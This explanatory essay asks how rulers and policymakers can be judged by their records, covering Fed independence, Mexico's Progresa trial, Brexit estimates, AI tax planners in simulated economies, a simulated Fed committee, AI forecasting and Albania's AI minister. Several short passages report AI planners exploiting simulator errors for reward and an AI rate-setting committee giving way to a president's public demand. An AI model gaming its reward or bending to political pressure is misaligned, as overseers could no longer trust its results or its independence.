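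Donald Trump has publicly pressured the Fed. In August 2025 he announced that he was removing Lisa Cook, one of its seven governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*, reports that Cook denies the allegation and says the case was about her refusal to bow to political pressure over interest rates. In January 2026 the administration also opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair, but later dropped it.

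On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Cook could stay, because Trump had not given her enough notice or a chance to respond, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) explains. According to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026), Trump created a White House committee in October to investigate her and called her to a hearing on 5 November. Her lawyer replied that she was not legally obliged to attend.

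Chief Justice John Roberts cited a kind of track record in support of the Fed's independence. NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure* (2026) quotes his remark that "ruinous financial panics" followed when the country last gave up the idea of an independent bank. But the United States had no central bank for most of that period, which lasted until 1913, so the panics are poor evidence of how a central bank would perform under a president's control. Nixon's pressure on the Fed is more relevant evidence.

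The dispute also makes the Fed's future record harder to interpret. If the Fed cuts rates after a president has demanded it and inflation rises, observers won't know whether the governors misjudged the economy or feared for their jobs. But protecting governors can also let one with a poor record on inflation keep voting for years, because they serve 14-year terms and a president can remove them only for cause.

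Kevin Warsh, whom Trump chose to succeed Powell, said in July that the Fed would stay independent and bring inflation down. He has long argued that publishing expected interest rates ties policymakers to a plan even when the economy changes. Global Finance reports that in June he withheld his own projection, which he called "not helpful in the conduct of policy". Fortune (2026) reports that he has also asked a task force to consider changes to the Fed's quarterly projections. Policymakers might make better decisions without these projections, but outsiders would have fewer forecasts to score.

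### What the inflation record leaves out

Inflation and interest rates do not show who paid for a central bank's decisions, or how much. A central bank could meet its inflation target and still have paid too much to do it. When the Bank of England raised its rate to 5.25%, savers earned more and families with new mortgages paid more. Between 2009 and 2021 it also bought bonds to support the economy, eventually holding £895 billion of them. By official estimates, the Treasury may have to cover losses of more than £100 billion on these purchases over their lifetime.

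Individual members are also hard to score. The Bank publishes how each member voted, but an outside member casts only about 24 votes in one three-year term, and it takes about 150 independent decisions to recognise someone who is right 60% of the time. Members often face the same question at several meetings in a row, so their votes are far from independent, and nobody knows afterwards which votes were right.

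The Bank of England's inflation record does not show whether 2% was the right target. The government chose that target, and it kept decisions about taxes, pensions and hospitals, on which voters disagree much more than about stable prices. If the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee made those decisions too, there would no longer be a single target to judge it by.

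## Policies tested by trials and comparison cases

Many policies can start in some places before others, and the places that start later show roughly what would have happened without the policy. Researchers can then evaluate the policy regardless of who chose it. In a randomised trial, who gets the policy first is decided at random. In a quasi-experiment, researchers use a comparison that events have created, as Jones and Olken did with leaders' deaths. British interest rates don't allow a comparison between places, because the Bank of England sets one rate for the whole country, so nobody can see what inflation would have been in 2022 with different rates.

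### Mexico's Progresa

In August 1997 the government of President Ernesto Zedillo launched Progresa, which paid poor rural mothers if their children attended at least 85% of school days and the family went to health check-ups. Payments rose as children moved up through school, and in secondary school they were higher for girls, who were more likely to drop out.

The programme could not reach every village at once, so its designers used the delay to run a trial. They selected 506 poor villages in seven states, with about 24,000 households in total, and randomly chose 320 to start in the spring of 1998. The other 186 waited until the end of 1999.

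*effect of Progresa = average outcome in the 320 villages − average outcome in the 186 villages*

This subtraction works because villages with good schools, bad harvests or energetic mayors were equally likely to be in either group. Having hundreds of villages matters more than having thousands of households, because families in one village use the same school and suffer the same droughts.

The economist T. Paul Schultz found that Progresa raised enrolment by only about 3.5 percentage points across all grades studied, because most younger children already went to school. The effect was much larger at the end of primary school, where only about 58% of children had previously gone on to secondary school. Progresa raised this share by 11 points overall, 15 for girls and 6.5 for boys. Another economist, Paul Gertler, found that young children in the programme were ill less often, about a centimetre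 taller and about a quarter less likely to be anaemic. Mothers reported the illnesses and may have wanted to please the people paying them, but this wouldn't have affected the height measurements or blood tests. An early evaluation found no improvement in test scores.

The trial can't show much about lasting effects, because the comparison villages joined the programme after less than two years. Susan Parker and Tom Vogl studied those effects by comparing children according to when the programme reached their area and how old they were at the time. NBER's *Conditional Cash Transfers Boosted Education and Earnings* (2018) reports that growing up with Progresa added 1.4 years of schooling on average and made girls 30 percentage points, and boys 18 points, more likely to get some secondary education. This evidence is weaker than the trial's, because officials chose which areas joined early instead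 of assigning them at random. Parker and Todd reviewed the whole literature in *Conditional Cash Transfers* (2017). The Maryland Population Research Center quotes their conclusion that the programme "alleviates poverty and creates few negative incentive effects", though much of the evidence came from the programme's first few years in the countryside.

Progresa's trial compared the programme with no programme, so it could not show whether spending the money on teachers, or paying it without conditions, would have done more good. Sarah Baird, Craig McIntosh and Berk Özler later tested the conditions in a trial in Malawi. They found that payments tied to attendance kept more girls in school, while payments without conditions did more to reduce teenage pregnancy and marriage. A government would still have to decide which of those results matters more, even if the trial were perfect.

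### Did the evidence save the programme?

In 2000 Vicente Fox won the presidency and ended 71 years of rule by Zedillo's party. New Mexican presidents had usually scrapped their predecessors' anti-poverty programmes, but Fox kept Progresa, extended it to cities and renamed it Oportunidades. Santiago Levy, an economist who had helped design it, later credited the programme's survival partly to the evaluation by outside researchers.

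Levy may be right, but Fox had other reasons to keep the programme. It already paid more than two million families, and his party had no majority in Congress. Nobody can observe what Fox would have done without the trial. In 2019 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador abolished the programme despite two decades of evidence, and introduced scholarships that did not require health check-ups.

Evidence from larger samples is also mixed. Jonas Hjort and colleagues ran a trial with Brazilian municipalities and found that telling mayors about research on tax reminder letters made their cities about ten percentage points more likely to send such letters. But Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 trials in 30 American cities and found that the cities had adopted the tested change only 27% of the time, and that stronger evidence made little difference to adoption. Cities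 were much more likely to adopt a change to a letter they already sent than to start sending a new one.

### How synthetic control works

A country can't leave the European Union in randomly chosen villages. To estimate what Brexit did to the British economy, researchers have mostly used synthetic control, a weighted mix of untreated places built to imitate what a treated place would have done without the policy. Abadie (2020), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, explains the method he helped to invent:

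1. Choose the countries that may go into the mix, leaving out any that adopted a similar policy or suffered a large shock of their own.
2. Choose what the mix should match from the years before the policy, such as growth, investment and education.
3. Find the weights that bring the mix as close as possible to the treated country on those measures. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to 1.
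4. Keep the weights fixed and calculate how the mix did after the policy began.
5. Subtract the result from what happened in the treated country.

With three countries to choose from, steps 4 and 5 are:

*outcome without the policy = (w₁ × outcome in country 1) + (w₂ × outcome in country 2) + (w₃ × outcome in country 3)*

*effect = actual outcome − outcome without the policy*

In step 3, the computer looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

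*sum over all measures of: importance × (treated country's value − weighted average of the others)²*

A hypothetical country called Leaver votes to leave a trading bloc, and researchers want to match its growth in two earlier five-year periods.

| | Growth 6–10 years before the vote | Growth 1–5 years before | Growth 1–5 years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaver | 10% | 6% | 5% |
| Country A | 14% | 4% | 12% |
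| Country B | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| Country C | 10% | 12% | 6% |

An equal mix of all three countries matches Leaver in the earlier period but grew by 8% in the later one, two percentage points more than Leaver. A mix of half A and half B matches Leaver exactly in both periods, so C gets a weight of zero. After the vote, this mix grew by 8% and Leaver by 5%, so the estimated effect of leaving is three percentage points less growth.

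Suppose country A grew by 12% only because it discovered oil after the vote. Without the oil, it would have grown by 6% and the mix by 5%, the same as Leaver, so the estimated loss would disappear. The match before the vote was perfect in both cases, so a perfect match can't rule out errors from something that later happens to only one of the countries.

### What Brexit cost

Born, Müller and colleagues, in *The costs of economic nationalism*, used synthetic control to estimate that the 2016 Brexit vote had reduced British output by 1.7% to 2.5% by the end of 2018, before Britain left the EU. In the most discussed recent study, *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025), Bloom, Bunn and colleagues compared Britain with 33 countries, weighting them in five ways, and found losses of 6% to 10% of GDP per person by early 2025, averaging 8%. The Miami Herald's *Factbox-How Brexit is estimated to have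 hit the UK economy* and Euronews (2026) report several other estimates.

| Estimate by | Compared with | Loss | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born and colleagues | Synthetic control | 1.7–2.5% | End of 2018 |
| John Springford, Centre for European Reform | Synthetic control | 5.5% | June 2022 |
| National Institute of Economic and Social Research | Model of the economy | 2–3% | 2023 |
| Bloom and colleagues | Firms less exposed to the EU | 6% | 2023–24 |
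| Bloom and colleagues | Other countries, five weightings | 8% | Early 2025 |
| Deutsche Bank | Synthetic control | about 4% | 2026 |

The economist Julian Jessop thinks that Bloom and colleagues chose the comparison countries in their synthetic control badly. The United States has a weight of 61.4%, followed by Estonia, Greece and Italy. In *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*, Jessop asks why Germany and France are missing. Since 2016 British GDP per person has grown slightly more than Germany's and slightly less than France's. The United States, meanwhile, has had cheap energy, a large fiscal stimulus and an AI boom.

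Because of America's weight in the synthetic control, it overstates the loss by about three points for every five points of American growth that Britain would not have shared inside the EU. The weights also depend on what researchers choose to match. According to Policy Exchange, Springford's mix was only 31% American and included 14% New Zealand. In *Three reasons why you should never trust a “doppelgänger”* (2026), published by ThinkScotland, Jessop says that the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, estimated losses from 4.3% to 10.4% by changing the importance of different measures.

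But the United States can't explain all of the estimated loss. Bloom and colleagues found one of their largest losses when they took a simple average of the comparison countries, in which the United States counts for only about 3%. Their smallest estimate, 6%, came from giving the most weight to large and nearby economies.

France and Germany are not obviously better comparisons either. Trade economists at the University of Sussex (2023) pointed out that the kind of countries Jessop uses for comparison have the euro, larger manufacturing sectors and faster-ageing populations. Anyone who picks them now also knows how badly they have done since 2016. To guard against this, Abadie recommends publishing the weights before the outcomes exist.

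Jessop also finds an 8% loss implausible, because without it Britain would have grown faster than every G7 country except America. But the estimate is for GDP per person, which rose by only about 4% over the period in Bloom and colleagues' data. Without an 8% loss, it would have risen by about 13% in nine years, or 1.4% a year, which is slower than it grew for most of the half-century before the 2008 financial crisis.

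Comparing firms within Britain avoids having to choose comparison countries. Bloom and colleagues scored about 7,000 firms from 0 to 1 on their links with the EU before the vote, such as exports, imports and European staff. After the vote, investment by a firm with the average score of 0.1 grew 1.7 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without those links, which adds up to about 12% less investment after seven years. Allowing for COVID made little difference, since most of the firms it hit hardest did not have close links to Europe. Jessop replies that firms selling to Europe may have suffered from Europe's own weak economy. On the other hand, the comparison misses any harm to firms without EU links, which may have lost British customers.

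Northern Ireland is another useful comparison, because it kept much of its access to the EU's single market. *Measuring the Regional Economic Cost of Brexit* (Alabrese, Edenhofer and colleagues, 2026) built synthetic controls for UK regions from 31 combinations of possible comparison places, giving more weight to the combinations that had best predicted growth before the vote. Most regions fell behind their synthetic controls, but Northern Ireland did not. A UK-wide problem, such as expensive energy, would not easily explain that difference.

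The early and late estimates don't contradict each other, since the effects grew over time. The spread among recent ones mostly reflects disagreement about the counterfactual. New data can also move them. *The macro impact of Brexit*, an online replication of Bloom and colleagues' country comparison, finds a gap about one point smaller after official revisions to British GDP. The evidence makes a loss very likely, and its size could reasonably be anywhere from 2% to 8%. I would put

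 less weight on the top of that range, because it depends most on how well America did.

The uncertainty also makes it harder to score the economists who warned against leaving. Before the referendum they forecast an average long-run loss of about 4%, which was accurate if the Deutsche Bank estimate is right but only half the true loss if the 8% estimate is right. The Treasury made a short-term forecast that is easier to score. In May 2016 the Treasury predicted that a vote to leave would cause a recession within a year and raise unemployment by about 500,000, but the economy kept growing and unemployment fell.

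### Can experts predict the results of trials?

A policy's effects are easier to measure in a trial than they were for Brexit, so trials are a fairer test of whether experts know which policies work. In a 2018 study, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid nearly 10,000 people online to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. The encouragement varied by group, and included a higher rate of pay, a donation to charity and a comparison with other people. DellaVigna and Pope then asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard each of 15 groups had worked.

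The experts' average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than the forecasts of 96% of the individual experts. Professors did no better than junior academics, and frequently cited experts did no better than others. Non-experts were less accurate about the size of the effects but about as good at ranking them. A government that wants to know what will work should therefore average many forecasts instead of asking the most eminent expert.

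Prediction seems harder when the task is less simple. Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 programmes to encourage exercise among about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Outside judges could not predict which programmes would work best.

Experts who learn from published trials may also expect too much. DellaVigna and Linos studied nudges, small changes to things like letters and forms that make people more likely to act. In trials from academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who did what the researchers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials covering 23 million people, run by two American teams that worked with governments, the average was 1.4 points.

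DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to journals' preference for striking results, made worse by small trials. If chance typically moves a small trial's result by three points, the result must be at least about 5.9 points to be statistically significant. If journals print only significant successes, the published result of such a trial for a nudge with a true effect of 1.4 points will be at least four times the true effect. Ministers who announce only their successful pilots will mislead voters in the same way.

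### Where trials stop working

A policy that works in a trial may fail when a government expands it. In Kenya, Tessa Bold and colleagues randomly assigned schools to get an extra teacher on a short-term contract, through either a charity or the government. Pupils' test scores rose in schools where the charity provided the teacher, but not where the government did.

A policy's effects also vary from place to place. In 2007 New York City started a programme modelled on Progresa. It reduced poverty while the payments lasted, but did little for most pupils' schooling. Nearly all the city's younger children already went to school, so paying families to send them could not raise attendance much.

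Wars and constitutions are even harder to test, and no government can fight a war in only half its provinces as a trial. Comparison cases can help estimate some of the consequences. Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal first used synthetic control to study terrorism in the Basque Country, and estimated that terrorism had reduced income per person there by about 10%. But a similar estimate for a war would not show what the enemy would have done without the war.

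Officials also choose which policies to test. A minister can test a policy that is almost certain to work and avoid testing a favourite project that might fail. If voters judged ministers by their tested policies, ministers would have a reason to prefer policies with quick, measurable results, just as English hospitals favoured patients covered by a target.

### From tested policies to a tested ruler

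Adding up the effects of a ruler's policies would require a common unit for school attendance, anaemia and income, and people would disagree about the weights, as they do when judging presidents. It would also require dividing the credit for each policy. Levy helped design Progresa, Zedillo approved it and Fox extended it to the cities. Many of the children Progresa helped grew up under later presidents.

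A count of successes can be misleading. Suppose one minister tests ten policies in pilots costing 1 million euros each. Four work, and she adopts only those. Another minister adopts ten policies without testing them, and six work. If each policy adopted nationally gains 50 million euros when it works and loses 50 million when it fails, the first minister gains 190 million and the second 100 million. The first governed better despite her lower success rate, because she dropped the policies that failed.

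The larger problem is that few decisions are tested. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2021 that, according to an official 2019 analysis, only 8% of spending on the government's major projects had robust plans for measuring its effects, and about 64% had no evaluation plans. Rulers' important decisions are probably tested well even less often, since major projects don't include wars, most tax changes or the choice of ministers.

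Suppose the share of a ruler's decisions that are tested were also 8%. A ruler who got every tested decision right and tossed a coin for the rest would be right 54% of the time. A ruler who tossed a coin for the tested decisions and got 60% of the rest right would be right 59% of the time, but would look much worse in the trials. The tested decisions are useful evidence about the rest only if both depend on the same skill, and choosing a good cash-transfer programme may take different skills from handling a rebellion.

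Zedillo's record shows the difficulty of judging a ruler by trials and comparison cases. Besides launching Progresa, he dealt with the collapse of the peso within weeks of taking office, rescued the banks at enormous public expense, sent the army against the Zapatista rebels and agreed to an electoral reform that took control of elections away from the government. Only Progresa had a randomised trial. Researchers can compare the bank rescue with rescues in other countries, though banking crises differ. The electoral reform, which helped make it possible for voters to remove his party from power, may have mattered more than any of the other policies, but researchers cannot observe what would have happened in Mexico without it.

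## AI policymakers in simulated economies

Researchers could run a simulated Mexico twice, once with Zedillo's electoral reform and once without it, keeping oil prices and the banking crisis the same. Any difference between the runs would be the effect of the reform. They could also put another president in charge of the same country in the same years, which is impossible outside a simulation.

Simulation also removes the problem of small samples. If researchers simulated 10,000 years under one leader and 10,000 under an average leader, luck would typically shift the gap between the two averages by only 0.07 percentage points, even with yearly noise of five points. But they would be measuring the leader's effect on the simulated country, which may respond to policy differently from the real one.

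### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), written mainly by researchers at the software company Salesforce, is the best-known attempt to train a policymaker this way. Four simulated workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade, and build houses that earn them coins. The most skilled earns 22.2 coins per house and the least skilled 11.3. The workers learn by trial and error to earn coins without too much effort. The less skilled workers learned to sell materials and the most skilled learned to build, although nobody had programmed this division of labour.

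A planner sets income tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years, and the workers share the revenue equally. The planner also learns by trial and error, so learning happens at two levels. The workers look for the best way to live under the current taxes, and the planner looks for the taxes that give the best result once the workers have adjusted. Its reward is:

*social welfare = equality × productivity*

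Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same.

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001:

*tax rate at a given income = (1 − G) ÷ (1 − G + a × e)*

*G* is the value society places on an extra coin for people above that income, compared with a coin for the average person. *a* is larger when many people earn about that income and few earn more. The elasticity *e* measures how strongly people's incomes respond to taxes. If *G* is 0.2 and *a* is 2, the tax rate is 31% with an elasticity of 0.87 and 12% with an elasticity of 3.

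The planner scored 16% higher than the Saez formula. Compared with no taxes, it raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%.

Part of the planner's gain over the Saez formula probably came from the formula being poorly tuned. In a later version of the study, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) found that the usual way of estimating elasticity gave about 0.87, but that the formula worked best with about 3, largely because the formula ignores trade between workers. The planner's advantage over the formula with its best elasticity was about 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. When the goal was a sum of the workers' utilities that gave more weight to the poor, the advantage was about 8% with four workers and 2% with ten.

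The 2020 study also tested the taxes on people, the closest it came to a pilot. Groups of four Americans played a version of the game online for real money. The researchers removed trading because they couldn't design a usable interface for it, and cut the tax bracket thresholds to a third because people earned less than the simulated workers. With people, the planner's taxes did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, whereas in the simulation they had done 16% better. They still beat every alternative on a measure that favours poorer players. Scores varied a lot between games, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage. But people also behaved in ways the simulated workers had not, such as blocking one another from resources and trapping one another in corners.

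### Language models as citizens

More recent simulations use language models as citizens and give each one a written description of the person it represents. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 workers whose skills follow the real distribution of American incomes. One worker's instructions describe a 32-year-old entrepreneur to whom higher taxes "feel like a punishment for success". Another language model sets the taxes and revises them based on the results.

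The planner's taxes raised social welfare by 93% compared with current federal rates. According to the paper's abstract, the planner also improves on Saez's solution, but in the paper's own tests a Saez schedule did better, raising welfare by 114%. The researchers had tuned that schedule inside the simulation, starting from the planner's taxes. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language-model planner beat the Saez formula in a different simulation.

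A gain as large as 93% is also a reason to check the assumptions. Karten and colleagues set the penalty for dissatisfaction so that a tax rate one bracket out of line would halve a worker's utility. A planner can gain a lot by pleasing such workers, but the paper offers no evidence that real entrepreneurs or teachers feel this way. Its main check against real data is that the simulated workers' incomes match American ones.

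Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, tested how simulated people respond to a cash gift. They put 100 language-model agents in a copy of a Nepalese lakeside town and gave 5,000 rupees to 20 of them at random. Almost two weeks later, the agents had spent only 3% to 4% of the gift, whereas real households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. Estimates for real households usually cover several months, which may explain part of the gap.

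The error would matter to a government planning a stimulus. If everyone spends a share *m* of any extra income, and all of that spending becomes someone else's income, then:

*total extra spending = grant × m ÷ (1 − m)*

A grant of 5,000 rupees leads to about 210 rupees of spending if *m* is 4%, 1,250 if *m* is 20%, and 5,000 if *m* is 50%. A planner trained in this town would learn that cash grants hardly stimulate the economy.

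### Why a good score may not carry over

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so patterns measured under the old policy may not hold under a new one. This is known as the Lucas critique, and Goodhart's law is a similar idea. For example, households that have spent 30% of every surprise tax rebate may spend less of a rebate they expect, because they saved less in good times and need the money to pay debts in a recession. A government that relied on the 30% figure would then overestimate how much rebates can soften recessions.

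Zheng and colleagues say that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because its simulated workers adapt to every new tax. They do adapt, and some learned to pay less tax by alternating between high and low incomes from year to year. But they can only do what the designers allowed, while real taxpayers can also emigrate, hide income or vote the government out. The simulation relies on the designers' assumptions about what people want and can do instead of old data about behaviour.

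Real data can replace some of these assumptions. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated households on American surveys from 2014 to 2018 and tested them on surveys from 2020 to 2024. The simulated and real distributions of household spending overlapped by 94.9%. The model was much worse at predicting how a particular household would change. Its reported errors imply that it explained only about 22% of the variation in changes in spending and 11% of the variation in changes in working hours. When incomes fell, the typical cut in spending was more than twice as large in the model as in reality. For a planner, knowing these responses matters more than knowing what people usually spend.

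Mi and colleagues also let a language model test tax policies in the simulation before choosing one. In a pandemic scenario, this raised simulated GDP by 10.29% compared with letting the model choose directly. They acknowledge that such counterfactuals "have no observed ground truth", so nobody can check how much of the gain would appear in a real economy.

The more policies a planner tries in a simulator, the more the simulator's errors will tend to inflate the best score. If 1,000 tax schedules would do equally well in reality, but the simulator's errors typically move each schedule's score by 4% in either direction, the highest-scoring schedule will look about 13% better than average. With only ten schedules, the best would look about 6% better.

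An AI planner can earn larger rewards by exploiting some of a simulation's mistakes. When Regmi and colleagues increased tourism twelvefold in a simulated town, businesses' revenue rose 4.6 times, but the businesses changed only about 0.3% of their menu prices. A planner rewarded for revenue could keep adding money to this town without causing the inflation that would follow in a real one. In 1994, after evolving virtual creatures that swam and walked, the computer scientist Karl Sims similarly warned that evolution would inevitably find and exploit any errors in the simulated physics.

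Even with a perfect simulator, people would have to choose a goal, and they disagree about goals for governments as they do about presidents. The AI Economist's taxes scored about 31% higher than no taxes on equality times productivity, because equality was 47% higher and productivity was 11% lower (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31). Someone who cared only about total income would prefer no taxes. The choice of goal also affected how existing systems compared. The Saez formula always beat American federal taxes on the weighted sum of utilities, but often lost to them on equality times productivity.

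In a 2022 study, Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind let people choose the goal by training an AI system to win votes from players of an online investment game. The system decided how to share out the returns, and new players preferred its scheme to several standard alternatives. But a majority can vote to exploit a minority. In one of Karten and colleagues' simulations with three workers, two kept electing each other as planner and left the third about 25% worse off.

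### Replaying the Federal Reserve

Researchers can test an AI policymaker on past decisions by giving it only the data available at the time. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) did this for 218 meetings of the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates, from 2000 to June 2026. Language models played the twelve voting members, using the members' biographies and the economic data of the day. The models discussed the economy, heard a proposal from the chair and voted.

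| Way of predicting the Fed's rate | Average error, all meetings (points) | Average error when the rate changed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 0.083 | 0.128 |
| Same members' opinions, combined without discussion | 0.075 | 0.136 |
| Assume no change | 0.126 | 0.370 |

These are good predictions of what the Fed did, which is different from what it should have done. A simulated committee that raised rates in the summer of 2021 might have spared Americans some inflation, but it would have scored worse. Kazinnik and Sinclair also reset the interest rate to its real level before each meeting, so the simulated committee never faced the results of its own mistakes.

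The other danger is leakage, which happens when a model has already read about the outcome it is supposed to predict. Suppose a model correctly predicts whether rates will rise, fall or stay the same 70% of the time, but answers correctly from memory in half of the replayed meetings. It will score 85% in the replay and 70% on future meetings. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites a study of language models that trade shares, in which much of their apparent profit disappeared once researchers controlled for leakage and for the omission of failed companies.

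*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) distinguishes memorising an outcome from using that memory in a forecast. The model behind the simulated Fed had memorised outcomes, since it could state 97% of the decisions when asked directly. To test whether it used those memories in its forecasts, Kazinnik and Sinclair compared its average error before and after October 2023, when its training data ended. The error was 0.082 points for the 196 earlier meetings and 0.091 for the 22 later ones. The simulated committee also made some of its largest errors at famous meetings, such as the emergency cut of March 2020, where copying from memory should have helped most.

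This is good evidence that most of the accuracy did not come from memory, but 22 meetings are too few to settle the question. By the paper's statistics, the true error could plausibly be about 0.05 points higher after the training data ended, an increase of more than half. The first two forecasts made before the Fed's decisions were also wrong. The system predicted a cut in April 2026 and a rise in June, but the Fed left rates unchanged both times. A revised version gets both right, but its designers already knew the Fed's decisions when they revised it.

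*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) checks for leakage in another way. It builds an investment portfolio purely from a model's recall of past currency returns and uses it as a benchmark for the model's forecasts. Developers can also train a model only on text written before a given date, though this leaves less training data. The surest test is to publish forecasts before the decisions, as Kazinnik and Sinclair planned to do from July 2026. With eight meetings a year, collecting 100 forecasts would take them more than 12 years.

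Researchers can also test simulated citizens against experiments on real people. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used a language model to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and were about as accurate for studies that were still unpublished when its training data ended. But these experiments mostly measured what people said after reading something, not whether they worked less when taxes rose. A harder test would be to simulate rural Mexico and predict how many more children Progresa would send to secondary school, although the answer is probably in the training data of any current language model.

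### Grounds for rejecting a planner

If an AI planner loses to a well-tuned formula in a simulation, as Karten and colleagues' did, the result gives a government no reason to choose the planner over the formula. A tax that simulated workers easily avoid probably has a loophole that real accountants would also find. But a bad simulator can make a good policy look bad, as the simulated Nepalese town would with cash grants. Regmi and colleagues found that replacing the language model behind their agents changed every outcome they measured, so a policy should fail with several different models before anyone discards it.

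Some failures don't depend on whether the simulated economy is realistic. Kazinnik and Sinclair told every member of their AI committee that the president was publicly demanding a cut of one percentage point. The message contained no new information about the economy, but the committee set a rate about 0.1 points lower than when the president pressed only the chair in private. When the president demanded a rise, the rate moved up by about as much. A government that wanted an AI rate-setter immune to political pressure could reject this one without knowing how human members would have reacted. If the committee had ignored the demand, that would have shown only that it could resist that particular message.

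## Certifying an AI for governing authority

Failure in a simulation can give a government grounds to reject an AI planner, but success in one is not enough to justify putting the planner in charge of a real economy. Certifying an AI system means giving it official authority based on evidence of its performance, and for that a government would need a record from the real world. AI systems now have good records in forecasting, but they have almost no experience as officials.

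### AI forecasters and superforecasters

*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, a contest in which AI systems and people forecast the same events. The best language models then did only about as well as the median forecast of ordinary people. By July 2026 several systems were statistically tied with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to score better than the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets.

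The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also accepts that its estimate becomes less reliable each month. Dominus points out that contestants receive the current market price with each market question. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026, and none, including Cassi and the superforecasters, clearly beat that price. A tie between those two may therefore show only that both stay close to the market.

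A contest with current human opponents gave a similar result. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points 94% of the time. People still took the top four places in the individual ranking.

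The best AI systems therefore seem to be about as good as the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, but ministers mostly need answers to other kinds. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of forecast. A plain forecast is about who will win an election, a conditional forecast is about how the economy will do if one party wins, and a causal forecast is about what that party's victory would change. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts told Alexander in November that the systems were probably still worse at these than top superforecasters. Causal forecasts would be the most useful kind for choosing between two taxes. At least one company has tried to produce them, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well its method works.

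### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI system a title. On 11 September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented the system, Diella, as the minister overseeing public procurement. EUISS (2025), the European Union's institute for security studies, describes Albania as the first country to appoint an AI system to its cabinet. Diella had started that January as a chatbot helping citizens obtain official documents. IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* reports Rama's promise that gradually transferring procurement decisions to Diella would remove opportunities for bribery.

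The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes a more modest plan, in which Diella would help write the requirements for each tender, suggest price limits and check that bidders' documents were complete. A human expert would review every recommendation before it became official. Most of this does not seem to have happened yet. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August, eleven months after the appointment, that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

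Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking bribes. Tirana Times reports that the agency's director and deputy director were put under house arrest. Prosecutors had not indicted anyone by August, and the contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders. The actor whose face and voice Diella uses has also sued the government. She told DW that she had agreed to their use for a chatbot for one year, and that nobody had told her they would be used for a minister.

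Diella therefore has no procurement record to score. If it starts to rank bids, auditors will need to know who can change its instructions, because an official could rig a tender by changing them. Voters know to hold Rama responsible, since he answers directly for Diella. But the Lowy Institute reports that some people in the region worry politicians will blame such avatars for unpopular decisions.

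### Driverless cars

Track records work much better for judging driving than for judging procurement. A car repeats one task all day, and researchers can count the injuries and compare them with those of human drivers on the same streets. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes the following comparison for its first 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026.

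| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo's cars were in about 183 crashes that injured somebody, while human drivers would have been in about 1,024 over the same distance. The comparison adjusts for where in each city the cars drive. It also raises the human figure because people don't report about a third of such crashes.

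The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) and found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. That figure is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles (Carrier Management, 2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and that the cars did slightly worse than people in Austin, though on a small sample. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's own 82%.

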